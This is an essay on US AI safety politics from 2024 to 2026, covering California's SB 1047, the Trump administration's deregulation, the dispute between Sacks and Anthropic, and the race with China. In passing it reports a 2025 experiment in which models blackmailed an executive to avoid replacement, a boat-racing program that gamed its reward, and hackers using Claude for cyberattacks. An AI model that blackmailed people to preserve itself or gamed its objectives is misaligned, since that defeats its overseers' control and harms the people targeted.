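Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Its final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered companies that adapted such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds.

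The bill's duties depended on "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal if a person did them, and other harms of comparable severity. The bill therefore covered some of the behaviour that people worried about existential risk describe, although it did not mention extinction.

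Before training began, SB 1047 would have required a developer to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down quickly, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the company would test for critical harm and respond to the results. The shutdown duty covered only models the developer directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This limit mattered to companies such as Meta that publish their models' files, because they can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

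Under the bill, a developer would have to test a covered model before release and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Cloud companies would have to check whether large customers planned to train a covered model, and employees who reported violations would get legal protection.

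Under SB 1047, the attorney general could sue over a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, that would be about $10 million or $30 million. The bill gave private citizens no new right to sue for critical harm. Developers had a duty to take reasonable care, so a disaster would not by itself prove a violation.

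Earlier, stricter versions of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division and required companies to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. In August Wiener dropped the division and replaced the perjury rule with an ordinary statement to the attorney general. He kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have to approve the agency's new regulations. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

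### The votes in Sacramento

All four sponsors of SB 1047 were Democrats (LegiScan, *Roll Call*, 2024), but Republicans put up little resistance at first. When a Senate committee approved the bill on 16 May, five Democrats voted for it and the two Republicans did not vote (Open States, *Vote on SB 1047*, 2024). Five days later the full Senate passed it 32 to 1, so at most one Republican voted against it (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

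By August opposition had grown. The Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill along party lines, KQED reported, and the full Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August. (Wiener's office first announced the result as 49 to 15.) Matching the names in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) to their parties gives this result:

| Assembly, 28 August 2024 | Yes | No | Did not vote |
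|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. The chamber had nine Republicans at the time, so the total is consistent with a near party-line vote but does not prove one. In the Assembly, more than a quarter of Democrats voted no or did not vote. Abstentions matter in California because a bill needs a majority of all members, not just those voting.

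### Democrats against Democrats

Wiener's central argument was that legislators usually act on technology too late. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen", he said, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. He also argued that the cost would be small. Only a handful of developers were spending $100 million on one model, and he said he had based their duties under the bill on the best practices of leading companies. A start-up that built an app on someone else's model would have no new duties unless it spent $10 million adapting the model.

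The bill's sponsors had different concerns. The Center for AI Safety cited its own extinction statement and a warning from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that it was "no longer obvious" that future systems couldn't cause catastrophic harm. Economic Security California Action was more worried about the power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over the computing that smaller companies need. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it and said Congress should handle the matter. After the August changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not fully endorse it.

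Nancy Pelosi, a former House Speaker who represented San Francisco, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She also said it would do more harm than good to California's efforts to lead on AI and protect consumers, as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Politico had suggested that she opposed the bill to weaken a possible rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told KQED that the matter had "nothing to do with elections".

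Zoe Lofgren represented part of Silicon Valley and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. She wrote to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable harms such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She also thought it premature to make companies pass safety tests while the federal government was still working out how to test for these dangers. Lofgren, Ro Khanna and six other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed.

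Much of the remaining opposition came from business:

- Meta told legislators that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models" and rely on standards that did not exist, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Start-ups build on models whose files anyone can download, and a developer that feared liability for what others did with those files might stop publishing them.
- Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, thought the bill would entrench the largest developers. Wiener thought it would protect smaller companies because it exempted them.
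- A coalition of trade associations wanted one national standard and cited Biden's executive order as the federal work that California should follow. A few months later the Republican platform promised to repeal that order.

Musk, whose company xAI was also building large models, supported the bill on 26 August, though he described it as "a tough call". He had endorsed Trump six weeks earlier, but on this bill he sided with Wiener. Pelosi opposed it, as did Andreessen, whose firm campaigned against it.

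### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, but in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also accepted that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act.

Newsom objected to how the bill selected models. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, and did not take into account whether anyone was using AI for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

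The two complaints imply opposite changes to the bill. The state should regulate more small models if they are equally dangerous, but less of what large models do if that work is mostly harmless. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener pointed out that Newsom had criticised the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. Supporters answered the second complaint by arguing that one general-purpose model can draft an email and help with a pathogen, so its present use is a poor guide to the danger. Newsom had a point on the first. An early version of the bill also covered some models below the threshold if they could be expected to match the performance of larger ones, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described, but Wiener had removed that clause. A performance test would have been closer to what Newsom wanted, though harder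 for a company to apply before training.

Newsom also had an economic interest to protect. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for avoiding a "tremendous risk" to that position. He argued for waiting partly because the federal AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks. That was a weak reason, because the election was five weeks away and Republicans were promising to repeal the executive order behind that work.

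The legislature let the veto stand. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had won. Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to propose better safeguards, and their work informed a narrower state law in 2025.

### Two bipartisan reports in Washington

Republicans and Democrats agreed more easily in Congress, where neither of the year's two main reports was binding. The first was a roadmap that Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published on 15 May, based on their closed forums. It recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. On catastrophic risk, the four senators asked Senate committees to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and design a policy based on the answers. They encouraged companies to test their models and hold back any that failed industry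 standards. But they did not propose a licence, a compulsory test or a threshold above which either would apply, and their roadmap was far weaker than the plan Blumenthal and Hawley had published eight months earlier.

The House task force, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, reported on 17 December. It recommended dealing with AI one sector at a time, mostly through existing agencies, and found limited evidence for restricting models whose files are public. The report's fifteen chapters covered subjects from farming to financial services, but none was devoted to catastrophic risk, even though Lieu had signed the extinction statement. The members probably agreed on so much partly because they left out catastrophic risk, over which Wiener and Lofgren had just disagreed.

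### How far the division was about risk

The Republican platform attacked Biden's AI order, but the order covered so much else that this is poor evidence the party rejected catastrophic risk. A Republican could fear a terrorist with a capable model and still want to repeal the order. Trump had told Fox Business in February that AI was maybe "the most dangerous thing out there", though he was talking largely about deepfakes.

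SB 1047 is a better test because it dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk. Nine of the eleven Assembly Republicans who voted on it were against. They did not oppose AI rules in general. On the same day, the Assembly voted 73 to 0 to make AI companies help people identify content made by their systems, and 75 to 0 for a bill on standards for the state's own AI contracts, which in an earlier version covered safety, privacy and nondiscrimination. So objections to other provisions can't explain the Republican vote on SB 1047. Republicans may have doubted the danger, or they may have disliked giving a state board and the attorney general power over how companies build models. The roll call doesn't show which, and some Democrats who voted no may have shared either motive.

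There is clearer evidence from Washington that members of both parties took catastrophic risk seriously. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, joined the Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, in proposing federal oversight of frontier models that could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Unlike SB 1047, their plan would have required developers to get a licence before releasing such a model.

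The events of 2024 suggest that the parties differed mainly over who should regulate AI and how much the rules should cover beyond catastrophic risk. Doubts about that risk were growing but did not follow party lines. Lofgren and Andreessen had them, while Wiener and Romney did not. On 19 December Romney's group, now joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill to create a safety office in the Commerce Department. Romney retired two weeks later, and the bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended.

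## 2025: the Trump administration's case that the warnings are exaggerated

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The new order is about two pages long and imposes no duties on AI companies. It makes "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and calls for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of that aim. He gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

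The order mentions neither catastrophic risk nor China. The argument that the danger was exaggerated came mainly from Vice President J. D. Vance and David Sacks, by then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. They argued that predictions of a sudden leap to superintelligence had failed, that the remaining fears were speculative, and that AI's benefits were too large to put at risk. They also questioned motives, claiming that leading companies profited from fear and that safety rules brought liberal politics into software. These claims are mostly independent, so some could be right even if the rest are wrong.

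### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris. The series had begun in Britain in 2023 as a summit on AI safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Most newspapers, including The Washington Times (2025), quoted his line that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

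In the version of his speech in *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), Vance compared AI to the steam engine and said that restricting it just as it was taking off would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He cited Europe's privacy law as a warning, saying that it had imposed endless legal costs on small firms and that some had blocked European users to avoid them.

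Vance said his argument didn't mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to Hodges (2025) in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. He ended with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and described such weapons as dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. This comparison allows for catastrophic risk, since a terrorist could get hold of the weapon, but not for the kind of existential risk that worries Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, in which AI itself resists human control.

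### The takeoff that had not happened

Sacks made the most detailed argument against existential risk on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. "Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote on X, using a hostile term for people who expect AI to end in disaster. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) is named after his description of the situation as neither too hot nor too cold.

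Sacks argued in a post that the evidence pointed away from a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. Five large American companies were competing at the frontier, their models scored about the same on standard tests, and each new release overtook the last. He wrote that this shouldn't be possible if one of them had entered a rapid takeoff. He also argued that models were becoming more specialised and that people still had to give them objectives, supply context and check the results. *David Sacks is correct* (2025), an entry on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the whole post with approval and adds that GPT-5 was a good product but no sign of either utopia or destruction.

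This is a reasonable argument against anyone who thought one company was already pulling far ahead of its rivals, but a much weaker one about what happens next. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a takeoff will ever happen, and that if it does, there was a 5% chance of seeing it by August 2025. If August passes without one, their estimate should fall only to about 48.7%, since 0.475 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 0.487. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, was the year's best-known takeoff forecast, and it predicted that AI systems would take over AI research in 2027, so a disappointing summer in 2025 could not refute it. Sacks acknowledged this himself, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

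He was probably right that competition makes it harder for one company or government to control everyone else. But competition does little to stop a company from losing control of its own system, and it increases the number of capable models that a criminal might use. In September 2026 several companies were still at the frontier, as he had hoped, but Basu reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were among those calling for a slower pace.

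Sacks also took comfort from the fact that models do not set their own objectives. But people who worry about control mostly fear that a system will pursue the objective its makers gave it in a way they did not want. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an example in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were at OpenAI, where researchers trained a program to steer a boat in a video game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. The problem came from the objective its developers had chosen. A boat in a game is a long way from a system that threatens humanity, and the example shows only that the problem exists on a small scale.

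### Speculative dangers and present benefits

In Paris, Vance complained that conferences about new technology tend to be too risk-averse. Sacks called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself", and Trump was still dismissing the warnings in September 2026. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents a more careful, academic version of this view. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argues that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. Politicians could accept this argument and still want companies to publish their test results, since that would hardly be a drastic policy.

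Both sides could cite evidence from 2025. In June, Anthropic published an experiment that gave models control of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 produced a blackmail threat in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 each did so in 80%. But the researchers had built the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in ordinary use. The experiment showed that blackmail was possible but did not measure how likely it was outside the laboratory.

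Evidence about misuse was harder to dismiss. In November, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a campaign against about thirty organisations, a few of which they breached. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded by demanding that Congress make AI regulation an immediate priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and no ally of Trump, told Murphy that people who wanted to capture the regulators were manipulating him. The sceptical case therefore had support outside the Republican Party, though LeCun's employer had a commercial interest in the outcome.

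The two sides disagree partly about who bears the burden of proof. Clark said in his speech that AI systems do not yet think independently about how their successors should work, but that he could not rule out that they would want to. A sceptic can fairly object that almost nothing can be ruled out. Clark's side can reply that if a disaster would be irreversible, waiting for proof means waiting too long. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should face restrictions until its makers show that it is safe. That principle is a strong reason to require a licence, but it is much less relevant to rules that only produce information. If the main problem is thin evidence, a duty to run tests and publish the results would help sceptics too.

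In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January, the White House based its argument on AI's benefits. Sacks signed the plan with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. They predicted "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", with new drugs, materials and sources of energy. They believed that regulation could smother this progress early, and recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal AI money.

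Large benefits count against a rule only if the rule would reduce them. Most companies that use AI to look for medicines would never have come near the reporting threshold in Biden's order. The Action Plan also complicates the administration's argument, because it attributes slow adoption of AI in sectors such as health care partly to complex regulation, but also to distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". So a hospital might buy more AI if there were better rules for judging it.

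Sacks had a stronger argument against prior approval. In 2025 he discussed "permissionless innovation", the freedom to release a product without asking the government first, with the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm republished the conversation as *David Sacks on AI, Crypto, and America's Technology Future* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026 he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation and medicine do, but both developed under regulators who knew what to test for. An office that had to approve frontier models before anyone had agreed on good tests might cause long delays without making the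 models much safer.

### Sacks, Clark and the charge of regulatory capture

In Paris, Vance repeated a suspicion he had voiced in the Senate in 2024, that large companies ask for safety regulation for their own benefit. Economists have long taken this suspicion seriously. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and design it to benefit themselves, a pattern now called regulatory capture. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money.

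Suppose complying with an AI law costs any developer $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $10 million would spend half. If the law drives the smaller company out of business, the larger one may gain more from winning its customers than it spends on compliance. Rules can also favour one kind of product. For example, a duty to monitor users or switch a model off favours developers that keep their models on their own servers over those that publish the files.

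In October 2025 Sacks applied the argument to Anthropic. Clark had given his speech at a conference of AI researchers and policy specialists in Berkeley, and published it on 13 October. He compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He said he was optimistic about the technology but also "deeply afraid". He said AI did not yet improve itself, but was beginning to improve parts of the next AI "with increasing autonomy and agency".

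The next day Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei rejected the charge a week later and aligned himself with Vance's position on AI. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, also defended the company. People following politics could now see a Trump adviser and a Democratic donor on opposite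 sides, which was a party cue even if neither man had mentioned a party.

Some of the speech fits Sacks's reading. Clark praised his company's latest model as excellent at coding shortly before describing signs that it seemed aware of being a tool, and warnings about a product's power can serve as advertising. He also predicted a crisis and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which someone who already distrusted Anthropic could take as a plan.

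But Clark's requests in the speech would have done little to keep out competitors. He asked the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor effects on mental health and children, and publish details about systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. He did not ask for a licensing requirement, and his own company would have been among the first to face the rules he proposed.

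The claim about the states was also exaggerated. State legislators were regulating insurance algorithms and facial recognition before Anthropic had any influence, and the company never fully endorsed SB 1047 in 2024. In September 2025 it endorsed that bill's successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Most of the law's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the $10 million company in the example would avoid them. Amodei also pointed out that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Damaging them would probably reduce Anthropic's own revenue, though the company would have less reason to protect the few start-ups that train competing models.

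### Telling a sincere warning from a self-serving one

A warning is less likely to be a product of financial interest if the belief behind it came before that interest. Clark and Amodei wrote about the boat in 2016, when OpenAI was a non-profit and Anthropic would not exist for another five years. This suggests that they were sincere then, but it cannot show that every later proposal was free of commercial calculation.

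Some people with nothing to sell also give these warnings. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Sacks's answer, in November 2025, was to blame public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant a billion-dollar network of groups funded by wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. Fortune (2025) named two of the alleged funders, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

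Money from such donors helps explain why so many organisations work on existential risk, but it doesn't explain public opinion well. People also worry about jobs, privacy and their children, and most have probably never heard of effective altruism. Clark had made a similar accusation against the other side, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was just a tool. Sacks and Andreessen invest in technology companies, so if a financial interest discredits a warning, it should also discredit their reassurance.

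In September 2026, Sacks advised worried laboratories to slow themselves down, which amounts to a tougher test of their sincerity. A company that paused alone would put itself at a real disadvantage, so pausing would be good evidence that it was sincere. Refusing would be weaker evidence of insincerity, because if one of four competitors stops and the other three continue, the world is only slightly safer and the company that stopped may fail. A sincere company would therefore want a rule that binds all of them, but a cartel that wanted to compete less would want the same rule.

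The most revealing evidence would be a company's choice between two rules that protect the public equally well, since a self-serving company would choose the one that hurts its rivals more. Such clean comparisons are rare in politics, but the revenue threshold in SB 53 comes close, because a company trying to burden small rivals would want to remove it. On this evidence, the 2025 charge that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture looks weak. The charge would be stronger against a system of compulsory licences, like the one Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, especially if the largest developers helped write the tests.

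A warning can be true even if it serves the interests of whoever gives it. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists." Both groups wanted bars closed on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because it was good for business. The bootleggers' profits were a reason to read the law carefully, but they did not make alcohol less harmful. Officials who distrust Anthropic's motives still have to find out what its models can do.

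### Safety rules and political bias

The January order treated bias as a defect in AI systems. TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans* reported an example Vance gave in Paris, where he mocked Google's Gemini for depicting George Washington as a black man. Sacks went further in his August post. He thought the most likely AI dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power in which "Trust & Safety" departments became tools of censorship. He had in mind the Twitter Files, internal documents which Musk released after buying the platform and which many Republicans regard as proof that officials pressed social media companies to suppress conservative speech.

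This is the most partisan part of the case, and it has some basis, since Biden's order covered discrimination as well as dangerous weapons. But the two subjects are easy to separate, because testing whether a model can help someone make nerve gas does not depend on anyone's view of diversity policy.

The administration's remedy has a similar problem. The Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a voluntary federal guide to managing AI risk. It also called for the government to buy only from developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Somebody in government then has to decide what counts as objective, and a Democratic administration could use the same power to reach different answers.

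The Gemini pictures are also an odd reason to be relaxed about safety. Google wanted more diverse images and had not intended to rewrite history. Bias can go in other directions too. In July 2025, Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions. In both cases, a wealthy company adjusted a model and got behaviour it said it did not want. This is a mild version of the problem described by people who worry about existential risk.

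### What the administration kept

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Removing "safety" from the name was consistent with Vance's speech, but the office continued to test models. It remained inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, as Cybersecurity Dive noted. A month later, the Action Plan assigned it more work.

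America's AI Action Plan says the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI would test frontier models for these dangers in partnership with the developers. The plan's rationale is that America leads in AI, so dangers found in American models preview what its adversaries will soon have. CAISI would also examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses and help agencies prepare for AI failures.

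America's AI Action Plan also discusses a problem other than misuse. It concedes that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and the model hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan therefore recommends research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on ways of controlling AI systems. It gives military usefulness as the reason and does not discuss extinction, but a researcher worried about existential risk would want much of the same work.

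| Subject | Biden's order and the work that followed | Trump administration in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from frontier developers | Compulsory above 10^26 operations | No general duty |
| Federal tests for weapons and cyber risks | AI Safety Institute, by agreement with developers | CAISI, by agreement with developers |
| Orders for synthetic DNA | Screening as a condition of federal research funding | Plan recommends screening, with enforcement |
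| Discrimination and misinformation | Part of federal AI policy | Plan recommends deleting both subjects from the risk guide |

America's AI Action Plan was stricter on synthetic DNA than its general opposition to regulation would suggest. Because someone trying to make a pathogen may need to order genetic material from a supplier, the plan called for federally funded institutions to use only suppliers that check both the order and the customer. It also called for enforcement rather than reliance on institutions' own promises. The rules would apply to research institutions and their suppliers, while AI developers would face no comparable requirement.

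Specialists in AI risk liked these parts of the plan. Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) puts the section on testing frontier models first among the recommendations he welcomed. Researchers at IAPS, an AI policy and security think tank, praised the proposals to respond to AI incidents and protect military systems.

Sacks signed the plan on national-security testing 17 days before he said the doomers were wrong. The two positions are compatible because in August he was mostly attacking the idea of a self-improving superintelligence. In the terms most bills use, the administration accepted much of the case for catastrophic risk and rejected the case for existential risk, though in speeches it often dismissed both as hand-wringing.

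The law firm Steptoe pointed out that CAISI cannot issue regulations, although its findings could lead other agencies to do so. CAISI also could not force developers to hand over models, so in 2025 the government needed the cooperation of a few companies, including the one Sacks accused of inventing the danger, to learn about the most dangerous systems.

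## 2025 to 2026: the argument that rules at home would hand the lead to China

Vance and Sacks argued that the danger was exaggerated, but the race argument can work even if it is not. A senator can accept that a frontier model might help someone make a pathogen and still think that slowing American companies would be worse, because China would then get ahead. That conclusion rests on four premises:

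1. The country with the best AI gains a decisive advantage over the others.
2. America's lead is narrow enough to lose.
3. Regulation would slow American developers materially.
4. China will not restrain its own developers.

The argument depends on all four premises. With a ten-year lead, the United States would have time for a slow regulator, and a rule that delayed developers by only a few days would not erase even a tiny lead.

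### From public spending to deregulation

At first, people in Washington used competition with China largely to argue for federal spending. The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported in 2021 that America had to win its AI competition with China. It called for federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year, the figure Schumer's group repeated in 2024.

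Companies had already used the comparison with China in their own defense. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which a photographer captured, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on what she called an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

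Democrats also invoked competition with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an Axios column in which Biden's senior officials said privately that they judged every move by whether it kept China from getting ahead. But Biden also called for rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he said in his January 2025 farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards.

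On 8 May 2025 Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on how to win the AI race. He said "America has to beat China", and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that "we want to win against China". They disagreed about what winning required. Cruz asked Sam Altman what would happen if the government had to approve models before release, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier Altman had asked senators for a licensing agency, but he now wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", a phrase that does not specify which rules would.

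By 13 September 2026 Trump had reduced the argument to one line. Speaking in Ireland, he said "Whoever wins AI wins", as Basu reported.

### What winning would mean

Trump's line can mean either that nobody could catch the first country to achieve a rapid takeoff, or that the country whose chips and models most of the world uses will earn the profits and set the technical standards. The administration's 2025 Action Plan mostly makes the second claim, saying that the largest AI ecosystem will bring economic and military benefits.

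The claim about a runaway lead is hard to reconcile with Sacks's case against a rapid takeoff. If companies keep overtaking one another, as he said, being six months behind is a handicap but not a final defeat. People who do expect a rapid takeoff have a better reason to care who gets there first, but many of them also think the winner might lose control of its own system. In March 2025 Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, pointed to another danger of trying to get there first, warning that a country close to decisive superiority should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects.

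If winning means having the most users, the speed of frontier research matters less than the speed of adoption. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained most from technologies such as electricity by spreading them through their economies, whether or not they invented them. A testing requirement for a handful of developers would do little to stop factories or hospitals from using AI.

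A narrower military argument seems stronger. A model that finds software flaws faster than defenders can fix them might be very valuable for a few months, even if the other side catches up later.

### How wide the lead is

In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines results from many tests into one score for each model, then measures how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score.

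This is only a rough measure. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, and companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. The gap also depends on the task. In September 2025, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI belongs to an administration that promotes American AI, so its conclusions need independent support, but Epoch also found American models ahead.

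Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that three times as many Americans thought China was more advanced as thought the United States was, although many were unsure. One likely reason is the attention DeepSeek got in January 2025, when it released a reasoning model comparable to one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Politicians who warn about losing the lead are therefore often speaking to people who think China is already ahead.

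How much a rule would erode a seven-month lead depends on whether it delays releases by a fixed amount or slows research itself. A rule that delayed every American release by one month would cut the lead to six months and leave it there, because the delay does not accumulate. A rule that made American research 10% slower would shrink the lead by about 1.2 months a year and eliminate it in just under six years. Opponents of regulation mostly fear a permanently slower pace, while rules on testing and disclosure are more likely to delay particular releases. If Chinese developers also learn by copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and the lead would shrink less in either case.

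### What safety rules cost developers

California's SB 53 is a useful test of this argument because it is one of the few American laws that deal directly with catastrophic risk from frontier models. Large developers must publish a safety plan, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and generally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They don't need permission to release a model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

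If compliance took a team costing $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. The $10 million is only an illustration, but the real cost would have to be many times higher before the money alone threatened America's lead. The law also adds only part of that cost, since the leading companies had published safety plans and run many of the same tests before it required them to.

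In 2021 the European Commission estimated the cost of complying with a different kind of rule, its proposed requirements for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit decisions. For a typical system worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or between 5% and 9% of the system's value in total. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model for weapons risks. But they do suggest that broad rules on ordinary uses of AI could burden small companies more than a frontier law that exempts them.

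Delay is probably a bigger problem than paperwork. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a new image-processing model in the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation there. Meta still built the model, so in this case the rules slowed access more than research. Requiring government approval before release would be riskier. If each approval took six months, most of the estimated American lead over China could disappear before customers saw the model.

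It is therefore plausible that licensing would slow developers significantly, but the case that disclosure rules would do so is weak. Politicians who cite the race with China against both need to show that publishing a safety plan is much more burdensome than it appears.

### China's own rules and ambitions

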